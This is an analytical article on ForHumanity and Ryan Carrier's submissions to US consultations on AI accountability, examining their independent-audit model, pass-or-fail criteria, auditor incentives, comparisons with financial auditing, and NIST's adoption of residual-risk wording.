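# Ryan Carrier's and ForHumanity's submissions to government consultations on AI accountability

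## Ryan Carrier, ForHumanity and the audit system it offered to governments

ForHumanity is a US non-profit organisation that writes rules for auditing artificial intelligence (AI) systems and offers them to governments. Ryan Carrier founded it in 2016 and is its executive director and board chairman. Carrier and ForHumanity have submitted written comments, testimony and draft rules to public bodies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Their central proposal is the independent audit, in which a certified outsider checks a company, for the public's benefit, against rules that neither the outsider nor the company wrote. ForHumanity calls its own system of audit rules, auditor training and licensing Independent Audit of AI Systems.

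Carrier came to AI accountability from finance. MIT Sloan Management Review's profile *Ryan Carrier* describes a 25-year career that included Standard & Poor's, Macquarie Bank and Nautical Capital, a hedge fund he owned that used AI algorithms. In a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, he recalled closing the fund in 2016, worrying about the world his two small sons would grow up in, and starting a charity "with no money and no plan".

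Volunteers do most of ForHumanity's work. Anyone may join and comment on the draft audit rules word by word, and ForHumanity decides which suggestions to accept. Under the terms on its *Independent Audit of AI Systems* page, contributors donate their work, and ForHumanity may license the resulting rules to auditors, consultants and software firms. Reported membership grew from between 400 and 500 in 2021 (one filing from that year contains three different figures) to 2,500 people in 98 countries by the time of the podcast, around 2025. Because anyone may join, these figures are better evidence of ForHumanity's reach than of its members' expertise.

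Carrier described ForHumanity in September 2021 as "unfunded", which was nearly accurate. According to tax data republished by the charity-data site Siviq, its income was $1,300 in 2020, $30,450 in 2021, $36,043 in 2022, $95,124 in 2023 and $29,137 in 2024. More than half of the 2021 income came from selling services. The jump in 2023 came from $70,000 in gifts, and the public return withholds the donors' names. In 2024 ForHumanity spent $63,369, of which $40,000 went to Carrier for a declared 60-hour week, and it ended the year with $2,718. The four other directors took no pay. Carrier has also appealed for donations on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. ForHumanity has a financial interest in its own proposal, since a legal duty to undergo audits would raise demand for its training and licences, but the sums were tiny up to 2024.

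### The consultations

A public consultation is an agency's open call for views before it writes a rule, a standard or a report. The agency publishes questions and a deadline, and anyone may answer. Officials read the answers and usually publish them, but don't count them as votes. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, consulted on AI accountability, it said it would rely on the comments and other public engagement to draft a report (NTIA, 2023). It received about 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, pointed out in its own comment that the NTIA has no power to impose rules, so the report could not bind anyone. A comment in such a process can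 fail to influence policy either because officials leave it out of the report or because lawmakers ignore the report.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was also preparing voluntary guidance when ForHumanity wrote to it. New York City, by contrast, was writing enforceable rules for Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

| Date | Body | Question asked | Form | Authors | Text |
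|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Sept. 2021 | US Federal Reserve | Probably banks' use of AI | Unknown | Unknown | Not found |
| Before Sept. 2021 | US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not found |
| 15 Sept. 2021 | NIST | What should a framework for managing AI risk contain? | Written comment | Carrier, Mark Potkewitz, Sarah Clarke, Markus Krebsz, Sundar Narayanan | Public |
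| 14 Sept. 2022 | NIST | What should change in the framework's second draft? | Written comment | ForHumanity, signed by Carrier | Public |
| 2023 | New York City | How should the city apply its bias audit law? | Testimony | ForHumanity | Hearing record |
| 2023 | NTIA | How can outsiders get reliable evidence about AI systems? | Written comment | Not confirmed | Public docket |

The only evidence of the first two submissions is a line in Carrier's covering letter to NIST, which names the Federal Reserve and the EEOC among the bodies ForHumanity had already helped. The Federal Reserve submission was most likely a response to a joint request by five financial regulators, the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was one of the five, and the FDIC's page for that request (2021) lists 49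 comments, none under ForHumanity's name. ForHumanity may still have signed one of the joint letters, such as the one from "AI Blindspot and 43 other organizations", or written to the Federal Reserve alone.

Besides comments, ForHumanity has sent regulators certification schemes, which are sets of criteria that accredited bodies can use to certify an organisation or product once an authority has approved the criteria. By September 2021 it had submitted one to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Around 2025 Carrier told the podcast that a scheme for AI under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was awaiting approval in Europe.

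### What counts as an audit

*Comments of ForHumanity* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021), filed with NIST in September 2021, gives the fullest account of the system. It lists three features that separate an audit from an assessment. First, certified practitioners carry out the audit. Second, they apply rules written by an independent third party. Third, "audits are not done for auditees, but rather over auditees", meaning that the auditor acts as a proxy for society, may earn only a fair market fee from the company, and bears the risk of false assurance (stating that a system complies when it does not).

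These definitions go back to *Taxonomy*, a paper from earlier that year in which Carrier and Brown (2021) complained that people were using "audit" for any deep look at an algorithm, and set out to restore the stricter sense that accountants give the word. (Shea Brown heads the AI-auditing company BABL AI.) They distinguish audits from assessments largely by whom the contract serves. An assessment has two parties. The assessor works for the company, may use their own method, suggests improvements and publishes nothing. The assessor never declares the company compliant, and so isn't liable for getting it wrong. An audit adds a third party, the intended users of the verdict, who are often the public at large. The auditor reports to those users and is liable to them.

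Assurance generally means giving outsiders evidence that an AI system does what is claimed and meets the rules that apply to it. Carrier and Brown treated audit as the strictest kind. Other kinds may rest on guidance that has no clear pass or fail, such as the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI.

Few others have adopted this vocabulary. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) listed the bias audit under "risk assurance", a category in which it considered independence helpful but not strictly necessary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which would include a colleague from another department. It also requires the assessor to offer concrete recommendations for improvement, which ForHumanity forbids auditors to do. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits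 of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), including Brown, later found little or no agreement on practices, taxonomies or standards for compliance audits. An official who read "independent audit" in a ForHumanity comment could easily have taken it to mean something much weaker than ForHumanity intended.

### Who does what

Carrier (2021), in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*, a guide that the NIST filing cites, divided the work among six parties. In order, the process runs like this:

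1. **ForHumanity writes the criteria.** Its volunteers turn laws and good practice into audit rules for a given country and type of system.
2. **A government or regulator approves or rejects them.** Where no regulator will take on that task, Carrier told the podcast, ForHumanity offers the rules to companies for voluntary use.
3. **ForHumanity trains and examines individual auditors**, who must keep up their education as the rules change. It also licenses firms to use the criteria.
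4. **A national accreditation service vets the firms.** In Britain this would be the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. It checks that a firm has the skills to certify others, reviews it regularly and publishes a list of firms under sanction.
5. **The company prepares**, alone or with a pre-audit service provider. The provider's advice is confidential. It guarantees nothing and bears no liability if the company later fails.
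6. **A different firm audits.** It gives the company no advice along the way and returns one of two verdicts, compliant or non-compliant.

The separation between the last two steps matters most to Carrier, who compares an adviser auditing its own client to a pupil grading their own homework. A firm may do both jobs, but not for the same client. The NIST filing puts no time limit on this bar, but Carrier and Brown described licence terms that prohibit combining the two roles for one client within a 12-month period, which would allow an adviser to return as auditor after a year.

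Two other features weaken the design. The company still pays the auditor, so the auditor's independence depends on fear of liability and of losing accreditation. ForHumanity also writes the rules, teaches them, examines the auditors and licenses the firms, a combination of roles it would be unlikely to accept in an audit firm. Carrier answers in the guide that governments approve the criteria and the accreditation service regularly reviews ForHumanity too, but this works only in countries where both agree to do so.

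Inside the company, the criteria operate at two levels. Some apply to each AI system separately. Others apply to the whole organisation, and these require three standing committees:

- The Algorithmic Risk Committee oversees a thoroughly documented risk analysis of every system that affects people, and reports to the chief executive.
- The Ethics Committee checks that a sufficiently diverse group of people had a say in that analysis, and handles what ForHumanity calls instances of Ethical Choice, the value judgements buried in technical design.
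- The Children's Data Oversight Committee looks after the special needs of children.

Carrier and colleagues wanted named bodies because a rule addressed to "the organization" lets everyone in it blame someone else. For the same reason, they put liability at the level of the chief executive, to whom the committees report, and had the board endorse the committees and make them "culpable for systemic failure". The filing's outline of the framework also includes "board culpability", without further explanation. They did not say which law would make anyone liable. An audit rule cannot by itself create legal liability for executives or directors, so this part of the scheme would need a statute, or a court willing to treat the audit criteria as the standard of care.

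The Ethics Committee has limited power. On the podcast, Carrier criticised the Axon ethics advisers who resigned over the company's plan to put its Taser stun guns on drones. He thought their duty was to advise in confidence, and that the company was entitled to change its moral framework as long as it obeyed the law.

### Why every rule must be pass or fail

Carrier and colleagues told NIST that ForHumanity breaks AI risk down into thousands of binary criteria, rules that a company either meets or does not. It does this because auditors are liable if they wrongly certify a company, but not if they refuse to certify it. An auditor who is unsure whether a company meets a vague rule will therefore find non-compliance. On this argument, vague rules hurt the companies that might seem to benefit from them, while precise rules let a company know beforehand whether it will pass.

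The reasoning is sound if auditors face a serious risk of liability. If lawsuits are rare and the client can hire another auditor next year, an auditor has a strong incentive to settle doubts in the client's favour. Binary rules would still be worth having in that case, but for the opposite purpose, to stop auditors from being too lenient.

Although a company cannot be partially compliant, ForHumanity's "binary" criteria also leave it some discretion. Carrier and Brown gave the example of a rule that all employees must receive training. Whether they all did is a matter of fact, but the company can choose to train them in a classroom or online. ForHumanity also sorts its criteria by verb. A company must satisfy a "shall". It can pass a "should" either by complying or by documenting why it accepted the risk of not complying, and it can pass a "may" by recording its choice. A company can therefore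 be fully compliant even if it has declined many recommendations.

An invented example shows where the judgement goes. (Neither the wording nor the numbers are ForHumanity's.) Take a company whose software ranks job applicants and which has a duty to "use representative data". Two competent auditors could disagree about that indefinitely. A rule-writer might replace it with four criteria:

1. The company shall name the population on which it will use the software, and its source of figures for that population.
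2. For each sex and age band, the company shall record the group's share of that population and its share of the training data.
3. Before training starts, the Ethics Committee shall set in writing the lowest acceptable ratio of the data share to the population share.
4. Every group shall reach that ratio.

Suppose the committee sets the ratio at 0.8 and the company names local job-seekers as its population. Women are 48% of job-seekers and 41% of the training data, a ratio of 0.85, which passes. People over 55 are 15% of job-seekers and 9% of the data, a ratio of 0.6, which fails, so the company fails. Any auditor with the same records would reach the same verdict. The company could have calculated these ratios itself months earlier, and critics now have a specific number to dispute.

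But if the company had named its own past applicants as the population, and only 10% of those were over 55, the ratio would be 0.9 and the same data would pass. It would also pass if the committee picked 0.6 as its threshold instead. The four rules cover sex and age separately, so data with almost no women over 55 could satisfy all of them. None of the rules requires a check on whether the past hiring decisions in the data were fair.

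ForHumanity acknowledges that such choices remain. Its *NIST AI RMF Draft #2 Feedback* (2022) lists data representativeness and "sufficient accuracy" among the Ethical Choices that belong with trained experts rather than developers. Carrier similarly said on the podcast that no law fixes how much a model's behaviour may drift over time, so the company has to set the limit. Under criteria like these, the auditor can confirm that the right committee chose a threshold, wrote it down and kept to it, but has no basis for failing a company whose threshold is too low. The rule-writer could close that gap by putting 0.8 into the criterion, but ForHumanity and the approving regulator would then be making the value judgement for every company, including those for which 0.8 is wrong.

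## Whether governments should require independent AI audits

Carrier and colleagues told NIST in 2021 that technology companies generally believe they can manage their own AI risks, but that the historical record is little reason to trust them to do so. They compared AI to companies' financial reporting, which they said was poor until common accounting rules were introduced in 1973 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, then required public companies to have independent audits against those rules. They argued that AI affects Americans' lives at least as much as financial reporting does, so compulsory audits would be "a natural evolution" for AI too.

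The strongest argument for requiring audits starts from the fact that companies know more about their software than the people it affects. A company that uses software to rank job applicants can test it, but a rejected applicant can't see the software and often doesn't know it exists. Investors in the 1920s had a similar problem with company accounts, though they could refuse to buy the shares. Honest companies also suffer, because they have no easy way to prove their honesty. Common rules and independent auditors help with both problems. The audits have to be compulsory because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

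### What the history of accounting supports

Carrier and colleagues have the sequence backwards. Congress made audits compulsory four decades before 1973. The Securities Act of 1933, a response to the 1929 stock market crash, required companies selling new securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and let it demand certified annual accounts from companies listed on stock exchanges. In 1973, the SEC recognised a new private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), as the source of accounting rules. The accountants' professional institute had been issuing rules since the late 1930s.

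Congress in fact required financial audits while accounting standards were still loose, and rule-writers developed firmer ones over the following decades. This helps Carrier answer opponents of compulsory AI audits, who often object that nobody has agreed on standards yet. But it fits poorly with ForHumanity's case for pass-or-fail rules. ForHumanity expects auditors who face vague rules to refuse to certify anyone, yet the auditors of the 1930s and 1940s generally certified companies' accounts anyway.

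Accounting also had advantages in 1933 that AI auditing lacks. States already licensed accountants, and accounts have a common unit, money. Financial auditors also claim less than ForHumanity wants AI auditors to claim. They give an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, ignore errors too small to matter, and can approve the accounts with stated reservations. A badly run company that is losing money can pass if its accounts are fair. A ForHumanity auditor would instead certify that a company had met every applicable rule on bias, privacy, ethics and so on, which is closer to a safety inspection. The success of financial auditing is good evidence that outsiders can check what a company says about itself, but much weaker evidence that they can certify an AI system as acceptable to the public.

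Carrier and colleagues admitted that fraud will defeat most systems of oversight for a while, but argued that it comes out in the end, "as Enron and Worldcom proved in the early 2000s". Those cases are poor evidence for outside audits. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited both companies and approved their accounts. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) raised doubts about Enron months before it collapsed in December 2001. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered billions of dollars of misreported costs in 2002. By the time the truth came out, shareholders had lost most of their money. Late discovery could be even worse with AI, because someone whom a faulty system wrongly rejects for a job may never find out.

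The Enron case does support a different part of Carrier's system. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. ForHumanity's ban on auditing a client that one has advised is aimed at this arrangement. After the scandals, Congress also set up a body to police auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes misconduct. If accounting is the model, compulsory AI audits also need a public body with the power to discipline the auditors.

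### What NTIA asked, and what ForHumanity answered

In April 2023, NTIA asked the public how to give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy", with replies due by 12 June. The 34 questions in its request, published in the Federal Register (2023), included what companies should check before and after releasing a system, what certification would need to work, which other industries offered useful models, and whether the government should require audits or licences.

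Of the roughly 1,447 comments, about 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing on behalf of organisations, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), whose principal author was Ellen Goodman. Industry supplied about 48% of the organisational comments (about 84), advocacy groups 37% (about 65), and academic and research bodies 15%.

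Searches of the docket and the web did not turn up the text of ForHumanity's comment, but Goodman cites it in at least five footnotes, which give a partial picture:

- **Pass-or-fail audits.** If auditors can be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions.
- **Certified auditors.** Certification should require auditors to accept that liability, have expert knowledge, follow a code of ethics, and protect the integrity, confidentiality and independence of their audits.
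- **Independence.** The US should apply the Sarbanes-Oxley definition of an independent auditor to AI, and someone should oversee the auditors.
- **Residual risk.** Goodman cites ForHumanity and Carnegie Mellon University on the way drug companies disclose side effects, which are a form of residual risk (what remains after all measures to reduce it).
- **The supply of auditors.** ForHumanity's certification programme appears among those that could help to produce more of them.

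These footnotes don't show whether ForHumanity asked NTIA to make audits mandatory. Goodman lists commenters who wanted mandatory accountability measures and others who thought voluntary commitments were enough, and ForHumanity is on neither list. Given what Carrier and colleagues told NIST, ForHumanity probably did not oppose a mandate, but its position in this docket is unconfirmed.

Goodman also describes ForHumanity as a charity "which provides AI audit services", but ForHumanity leaves the auditing to separate firms. The error is minor, but the whole proposal depends on that separation.

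NTIA could have made the comparison between AI audits and financial audits without ForHumanity. The Benton Institute's *NTIA wants 'the whole lifecycle of accountability' to assess AI systems* quotes Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, as saying that "like financial audits for the financial accounting system", audits would have a role in AI. The accounting firm PwC, which sells audits and so also had something to gain, made the comparison too and called financial reporting the "gold standard". A resemblance between NTIA's conclusions and ForHumanity's arguments is therefore not, by itself, evidence of influence.

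### The case for leaving audits voluntary

The Center for Growth and Opportunity and several allied think tanks objected to the premise of NTIA's request in their *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. They wrote that society already has ways to hold companies to account and that these will apply to AI. They wanted NTIA to describe the market's existing checks and identify any lasting failures before proposing new checks.

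They were right about the law, because a company that discriminates in hiring breaks it whether or not it uses software. Four federal agencies had said so in a joint statement that April. Their request for evidence of market failure was also fair, since Carrier and colleagues had supported their claim about self-regulation with the history of accounting rather than a record of AI failures. But existing law works badly when nobody can see the violation. The same four agencies complained that many automated systems are "black boxes", and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told NTIA that people with a discrimination claim may not know that an AI system played any part in the decision. This is a good reason to make companies disclose their use of AI and keep records. The legal argument alone doesn't settle whether they must also pay an outsider to check those records.

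The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, accepted that the law might have gaps. It favoured filling them and matching the rules to the level of risk. Goodman counts it among the commenters who thought voluntary commitments to outside evaluation would be enough, along with OpenAI, the Business Roundtable and the free-market think tank R Street.

Cost was one of the Chamber's concerns. Its technology arm estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another commenter, the Certification Working Group, called the cost modest compared with that of developing a system. Both can be right, because a $300,000 audit would add 0.3% to the cost of a $100 million project and 30% to that of a $1 million one. A uniform requirement would therefore favour large companies, and several commenters made the same complaint about licensing. Carrier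 and colleagues had told NIST that ForHumanity considers costs when it writes criteria but puts reducing risk to people first. That priority is defensible, but it leaves open what should happen to a small company that can't afford the audit. Exempting small companies would not be a good answer, because a start-up's hiring tool can harm as many applicants as a large company's.

The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers, objected that there were no mature, accepted standards for auditing an AI system's fairness. The history of accounting supports Carrier's position on this, as long as early auditors claim no more than they can establish. For example, a company could have an outsider check its published accuracy figures before anyone agrees on what level of accuracy is acceptable.

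PwC proposed something between a mandate and a voluntary scheme. Companies would have to disclose any outside assurance they had obtained, or state that they had obtained none. This would cost little and would embarrass companies that did nothing. But it would only work if customers or investors cared about the disclosures, and the people a company uses AI on without asking them are often not its customers or investors.

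### The case that audits are too little

Other critics doubted that audits would give the public enough power. In *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, written on behalf of the research institute Data & Society, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023) called for the law to require public documentation, impact assessments, and ways for people to obtain redress. They also wanted the public to have a statutory right to inspect AI systems and demand changes.

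This differs substantially from Carrier's position, in which the auditor stands in for the public. Under ForHumanity's system, a person who thinks the rules missed something, or that the auditor was careless, has to persuade the auditor, the accreditation service or a court. Under the Data & Society proposal, that person could look for themselves. Most people would never use this right, and few could make sense of what they found, but journalists, unions and researchers could. The two proposals are compatible. An audit covers the routine cases that no journalist will look into, and public access gives outsiders a way to catch a bad audit, which the Enron case suggests is worth having.

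The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Accountable Tech and the AI Now Institute were more hostile. In a joint framework that Goodman quotes, they warned that regimes relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and weaken regulators. They aimed this chiefly at audits by a company's own staff or hired contractors, neither of which ForHumanity would call an audit. But a company also hires and pays a ForHumanity auditor, so the criticism also applies to ForHumanity's audits unless the auditor's other obligations outweigh the fee.

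Another commenter, the Future Society, feared "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit to escape blame later. ForHumanity's system has no rule on how a certificate affects the company's own liability. If courts treated certification as proof that the company had been careful, a weak audit could leave injured people worse off than no audit.

### Who pays the auditor

The Center for Democracy and Technology told NTIA that companies may avoid rigorous auditors and hire superficial ones. To prevent this, Carrier relies on the fair-fee rule, liability and the threat of lost accreditation. The cap on fees stops a company from openly overpaying for a good result, but auditors still have an incentive to please a client who pays an ordinary fee every year.

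A hypothetical example shows how large the other two threats, lawsuits and loss of accreditation, must be to deter an auditor. Suppose a company pays its auditor $200,000 a year and will leave if it fails the audit. By wrongly passing the company, the auditor keeps $2 million in fees over ten years. If there is a 5% chance that the truth comes out and a court awards $20 million against the auditor, the expected cost is $1 million, so leniency is profitable. If the auditor would also lose its accreditation, and with it 30 other clients paying the same fee, another $60 million is at risk. The expected cost rises to $4 million, which is more than the auditor gains. Accreditation may therefore matter more than lawsuits, if the accreditation service is willing to revoke it. Losing accreditation is a much smaller threat to a new firm with two clients, and most firms in a young industry are new.

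Even a large firm may not behave as this arithmetic predicts. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $9 billion in 2001, and Enron supplied well under 1% of it, so the firm had good reason to give up the client. But the partners who handled Enron made the decisions, and they depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

Oduro and colleagues suggested in their comment that the money for assurance work should not come directly from the company being audited. For example, a regulator could collect a levy from AI companies and use it to assign and pay auditors. That would remove the incentive to please the client, but audit quality would then depend on the regulator's budget and judgement. Accounting offers no precedent for this. Sarbanes-Oxley funds the oversight board through a levy on public companies, but those companies still pay their own auditors. The Center for Security and Emerging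 Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also proposed to NTIA that auditors be required to wait several years before taking a job in the industry they audit. Such rules make auditors more independent but reduce the number available.

### ForHumanity's own conflict of roles

ForHumanity writes the rules, runs the exams and issues the licences. It doesn't carry out audits, so it has no audit clients to please, but it has other financial incentives. More criteria and more complicated criteria create more demand for its courses, and stricter treatment of licensed firms could cost it licence fees.

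American accounting divides these jobs. FASB writes the accounting rules, state boards license individual accountants, the oversight board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and the SEC supervises both FASB and the oversight board. The division dates partly from 1973, which Carrier and colleagues treat as the turning point. Before then, a committee of the accountants' own professional institute wrote the rules, and many of its part-time members worked for audit firms. The reform that Carrier and colleagues admire was largely meant to fix this conflict of roles, and it required FASB's members to work full-time and cut ties with their former employers.

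Carrier relies on governments and accreditation services to oversee ForHumanity. He and his colleagues told NIST that established standards bodies depend largely on industry funding, and that ForHumanity provides some balance. NTIA proposed that federal agencies develop ways to recognise suitable audit methods and auditor certifications, which would have provided part of the government oversight in the United States. Public funding for the rule-writing, or a separate body to run the examinations, would address the conflict more directly.

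Goodman cites ForHumanity's certification work as a good example, then immediately raises a related worry that the supply of auditors could be cut off if too few bodies control who can become one, or if those bodies set their requirements too high.

### What NTIA recommended

In March 2024 NTIA sided with those who wanted requirements. Goodman writes that federal policy should not "lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices". The report recommends that agencies use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems "as needed". It also recommends guidelines for audits and auditors, a national register of audits, and rules requiring government contractors to adopt sound practices. The report lists another idea, drawn from accounting and close to Carrier's thinking, but does not formally recommend it. Public companies that develop or use AI would assess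 their own controls over AI risk every year, and outside auditors would vouch for the assessment.

This mandate is narrower and looser than the one Carrier and colleagues had in mind. It covers only high-risk systems, and only in some circumstances. Davidson told reporters that high risk would differ by sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024), so each agency would have to define it. An "independent evaluation" also need not be a pass-or-fail audit. NTIA's definition of an audit includes checking whether a company's claims are true. Where agreed standards are missing, Goodman accepts that auditors may weigh several factors instead, as long as they disclose how they did it.

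The report also concedes that requiring audits of all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible, because there were too few capable auditors and too few standards. GovAI, an AI governance research group, had warned in its *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy* that too few experts could audit foundation models (large general-purpose models on which companies build other products), and that outsiders often lacked sufficient access to them. It still wanted developers of these models to undergo third-party audits. Goodman would delay the requirements and let the prospect of them draw people into the profession. Accounting offers some support for this idea, since compulsory audits created steady work for accountants. The risk is that the requirements take effect before there are enough experts, and companies buy cheap audits from whoever is available.

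Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, rejected the recommendation on the day it appeared. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes her saying that the country should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers rather than "more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt faster. Voluntary frameworks do have that advantage, but they have the least effect on the companies that most need checking, because those companies are free to ignore them.

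NTIA had no power to carry out its recommendation. Much of its report built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a general requirement for independent audits of high-risk AI systems. Carrier and colleagues had predicted something like this in 2021, when they told NIST that the United States would get "piece-meal law making" and "sporadic mandates for the near future" unless the SEC or an equivalent authority imposed a comprehensive mandate on large companies.

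## Risk disclosure and technical standards: NIST, the EU and the UK

American companies have had voluntary guidance from NIST but no federal mandate. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers a system's purpose and the people it could affect, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers responses to the risks. NIST lists numbered outcomes under each function, and a company can aim for all, some or none of them.

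ForHumanity's September 2022 filing was a response to the second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which had come out the month before.

### Telling users which risks remain

ForHumanity's main complaint was that NIST's draft had no process for residual, or remaining, risk. ForHumanity wanted companies to disclose this risk to the businesses that buy an AI system and to the people who use it, and called this "the most critical adjustment NIST could make". It argued that disclosure would let users judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and would require companies to work out what the remaining risks are.

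The second reason is stronger because it holds even if no customer reads the disclosure. The first depends on how specific the disclosure is. Suppose an employer is choosing between two hiring tools. One supplier warns that its tool "may reflect bias in its training data". The other reports that in tests its tool rejected 12% of qualified applicants over 55 and 7% of younger ones. The employer can use the test results in its decision, but the warning would apply to almost any hiring tool. ForHumanity did not tell NIST how precise a disclosure should be.

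ForHumanity modelled risk disclosure on the drug label, on which a manufacturer lists known side effects. Drug labels are informative because manufacturers have to run clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews both the evidence and the label. Most AI companies have no such duty, so a rule on disclosure alone could produce many vague warnings. The comparison also works badly where one person uses the system and another bears the risk. A patient can refuse a drug, but the employer decides whether to use a hiring tool. An applicant might use the disclosure in a complaint after being rejected, but can't weigh the benefits against the risks beforehand.

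The other precedent was Article 9.4 of the proposed EU AI Act, under which residual risks "shall be communicated to the user". ForHumanity read this as support for informing end users. But the proposal defined a "user" as a person or organisation using the system under its own authority, and excluded personal, non-professional use, so the user of a hiring tool was the employer.

### What NIST changed

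NIST published the final framework four months after ForHumanity's comment. Its discussion of residual risk contains several phrases that appear in the comment but not in the second draft.

| Subject | NIST, second draft, August 2022 | ForHumanity, September 2022 | NIST, final version, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action on residual risk | None (the list stops at MANAGE 1.3) | Disclose it to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users" | MANAGE 1.4: document the risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users" |
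| Definition | None | "the sum of all unmitigated risks" | The same words in MANAGE 1.4, and a different definition elsewhere |
| Benefit to users | Not discussed | Disclosure tells them about "potential negative impacts of interacting with the system" | Documentation tells them about "potential negative impacts of interacting with the system" |
| Benefit inside the company | Not discussed | Disclosure makes the provider fully consider the risks of deployment | Documentation makes the provider fully consider the risks of deployment |
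| Names of the steps | Map, Measure, Manage | Use identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment | Map, Measure, Manage |
| Risk tolerance | "readiness or appetite" to bear risk | Separate appetite from tolerance | "readiness" to bear risk |
| Ethical choices | No separate category | Add ethical risk, and have trained experts manage it | No separate category |
| Incidents | Identify them and respond | Add a structured way for people to report them | Also inform affected communities, and let users report problems |
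| Comparison with the EU AI Act | A table | Correct several errors in it | No table |

The texts share too much wording for coincidence to be plausible, so NIST almost certainly worked from ForHumanity's comment or from another text that shared its language, such as a separate comment by a ForHumanity member.

The wording probably came from ForHumanity, but the idea was available from several places, so NIST might have addressed residual risk anyway. NIST credits nobody for particular passages, and says it drew on three workshops, comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and many small meetings. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, also asked NIST to take residual risks into account, though only in a passing sentence. NIST's online companion to the framework, the Playbook, cites a 2021 article by Henry Fraser and Jose-Miguel Bello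 y Villarino about residual risk under the same Article 9.4.

NIST also weakened the demand when it adopted it, by changing "disclose" to "document". A company can document a risk in a file that no customer sees. ForHumanity asked for acquirers and end users to be told about the risk, but MANAGE 1.4 mentions them as the people who bear it. NIST still wrote that documenting residual risks "will inform end users", which is true only if somebody shows them the document. That sentence makes more sense as an edited version of ForHumanity's sentence about disclosure.

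The borrowed definition, "the sum of all unmitigated risks", differs from the one NIST uses in its main discussion of residual risk. That one comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment. Suppose a company cuts a hiring tool's rate of wrongful rejections from 10% to 4%. The remaining 4% is residual risk under the ISO definition, but the borrowed definition, read literally, might leave it out because the company has mitigated that risk. ForHumanity can't have intended this, since Carrier and colleagues had described residual risk in 2021 as what is left after mitigation. The ISO wording is clearer, and NIST would have done better to use it in both places.

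The Playbook partly meets the demand for disclosure. For MANAGE 1.4, its *Manage* section suggests that companies set up procedures for "disclosing residual risks" to relevant downstream organisations and people, including those who buy or use the system, and that they pass on known limitations and warning labels. This is close to what ForHumanity wanted, but both the advice and the framework are optional. According to a notice on the page, NIST is revising the framework and will then update the Playbook.

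NIST did add one requirement that goes beyond disclosure. Under MEASURE 2.6 in the final version, a system's residual negative risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. A company following it can't simply list a serious danger and continue. But the company usually sets its own tolerance. ForHumanity's audit rules leave the same gap when they let a committee choose the threshold.

### The filing's other criticisms

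ForHumanity wanted NIST to use the vocabulary of ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, and of COSO, an American framework that many companies use for internal controls. It called the changes "minor tweaks" that would spare companies from using two sets of terms. ITI also asked for ISO terms but suggested, as a fallback, that NIST publish a table matching its functions to ISO's steps. ITI matched Measure to ISO's risk assessment and Manage to risk treatment. NIST kept its own names, which was a small loss because a translation table solves most of the problem.

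The complaint about appetite and tolerance has more substance. An organisation's risk appetite is its general willingness to take a kind of risk, and its tolerance is the measurable limit it then sets. An employer might accept some wrongful rejections in exchange for faster hiring (appetite) and then decide that the rate must stay below 5% (tolerance). When the two are kept separate, someone has to decide whether to take the risk at all before the engineers choose numbers. NIST's draft blurred them by defining tolerance as "readiness or appetite". NIST deleted "appetite" from the final definition, which removed the confusion but didn't add the step ForHumanity wanted, deciding first whether to take the risk.

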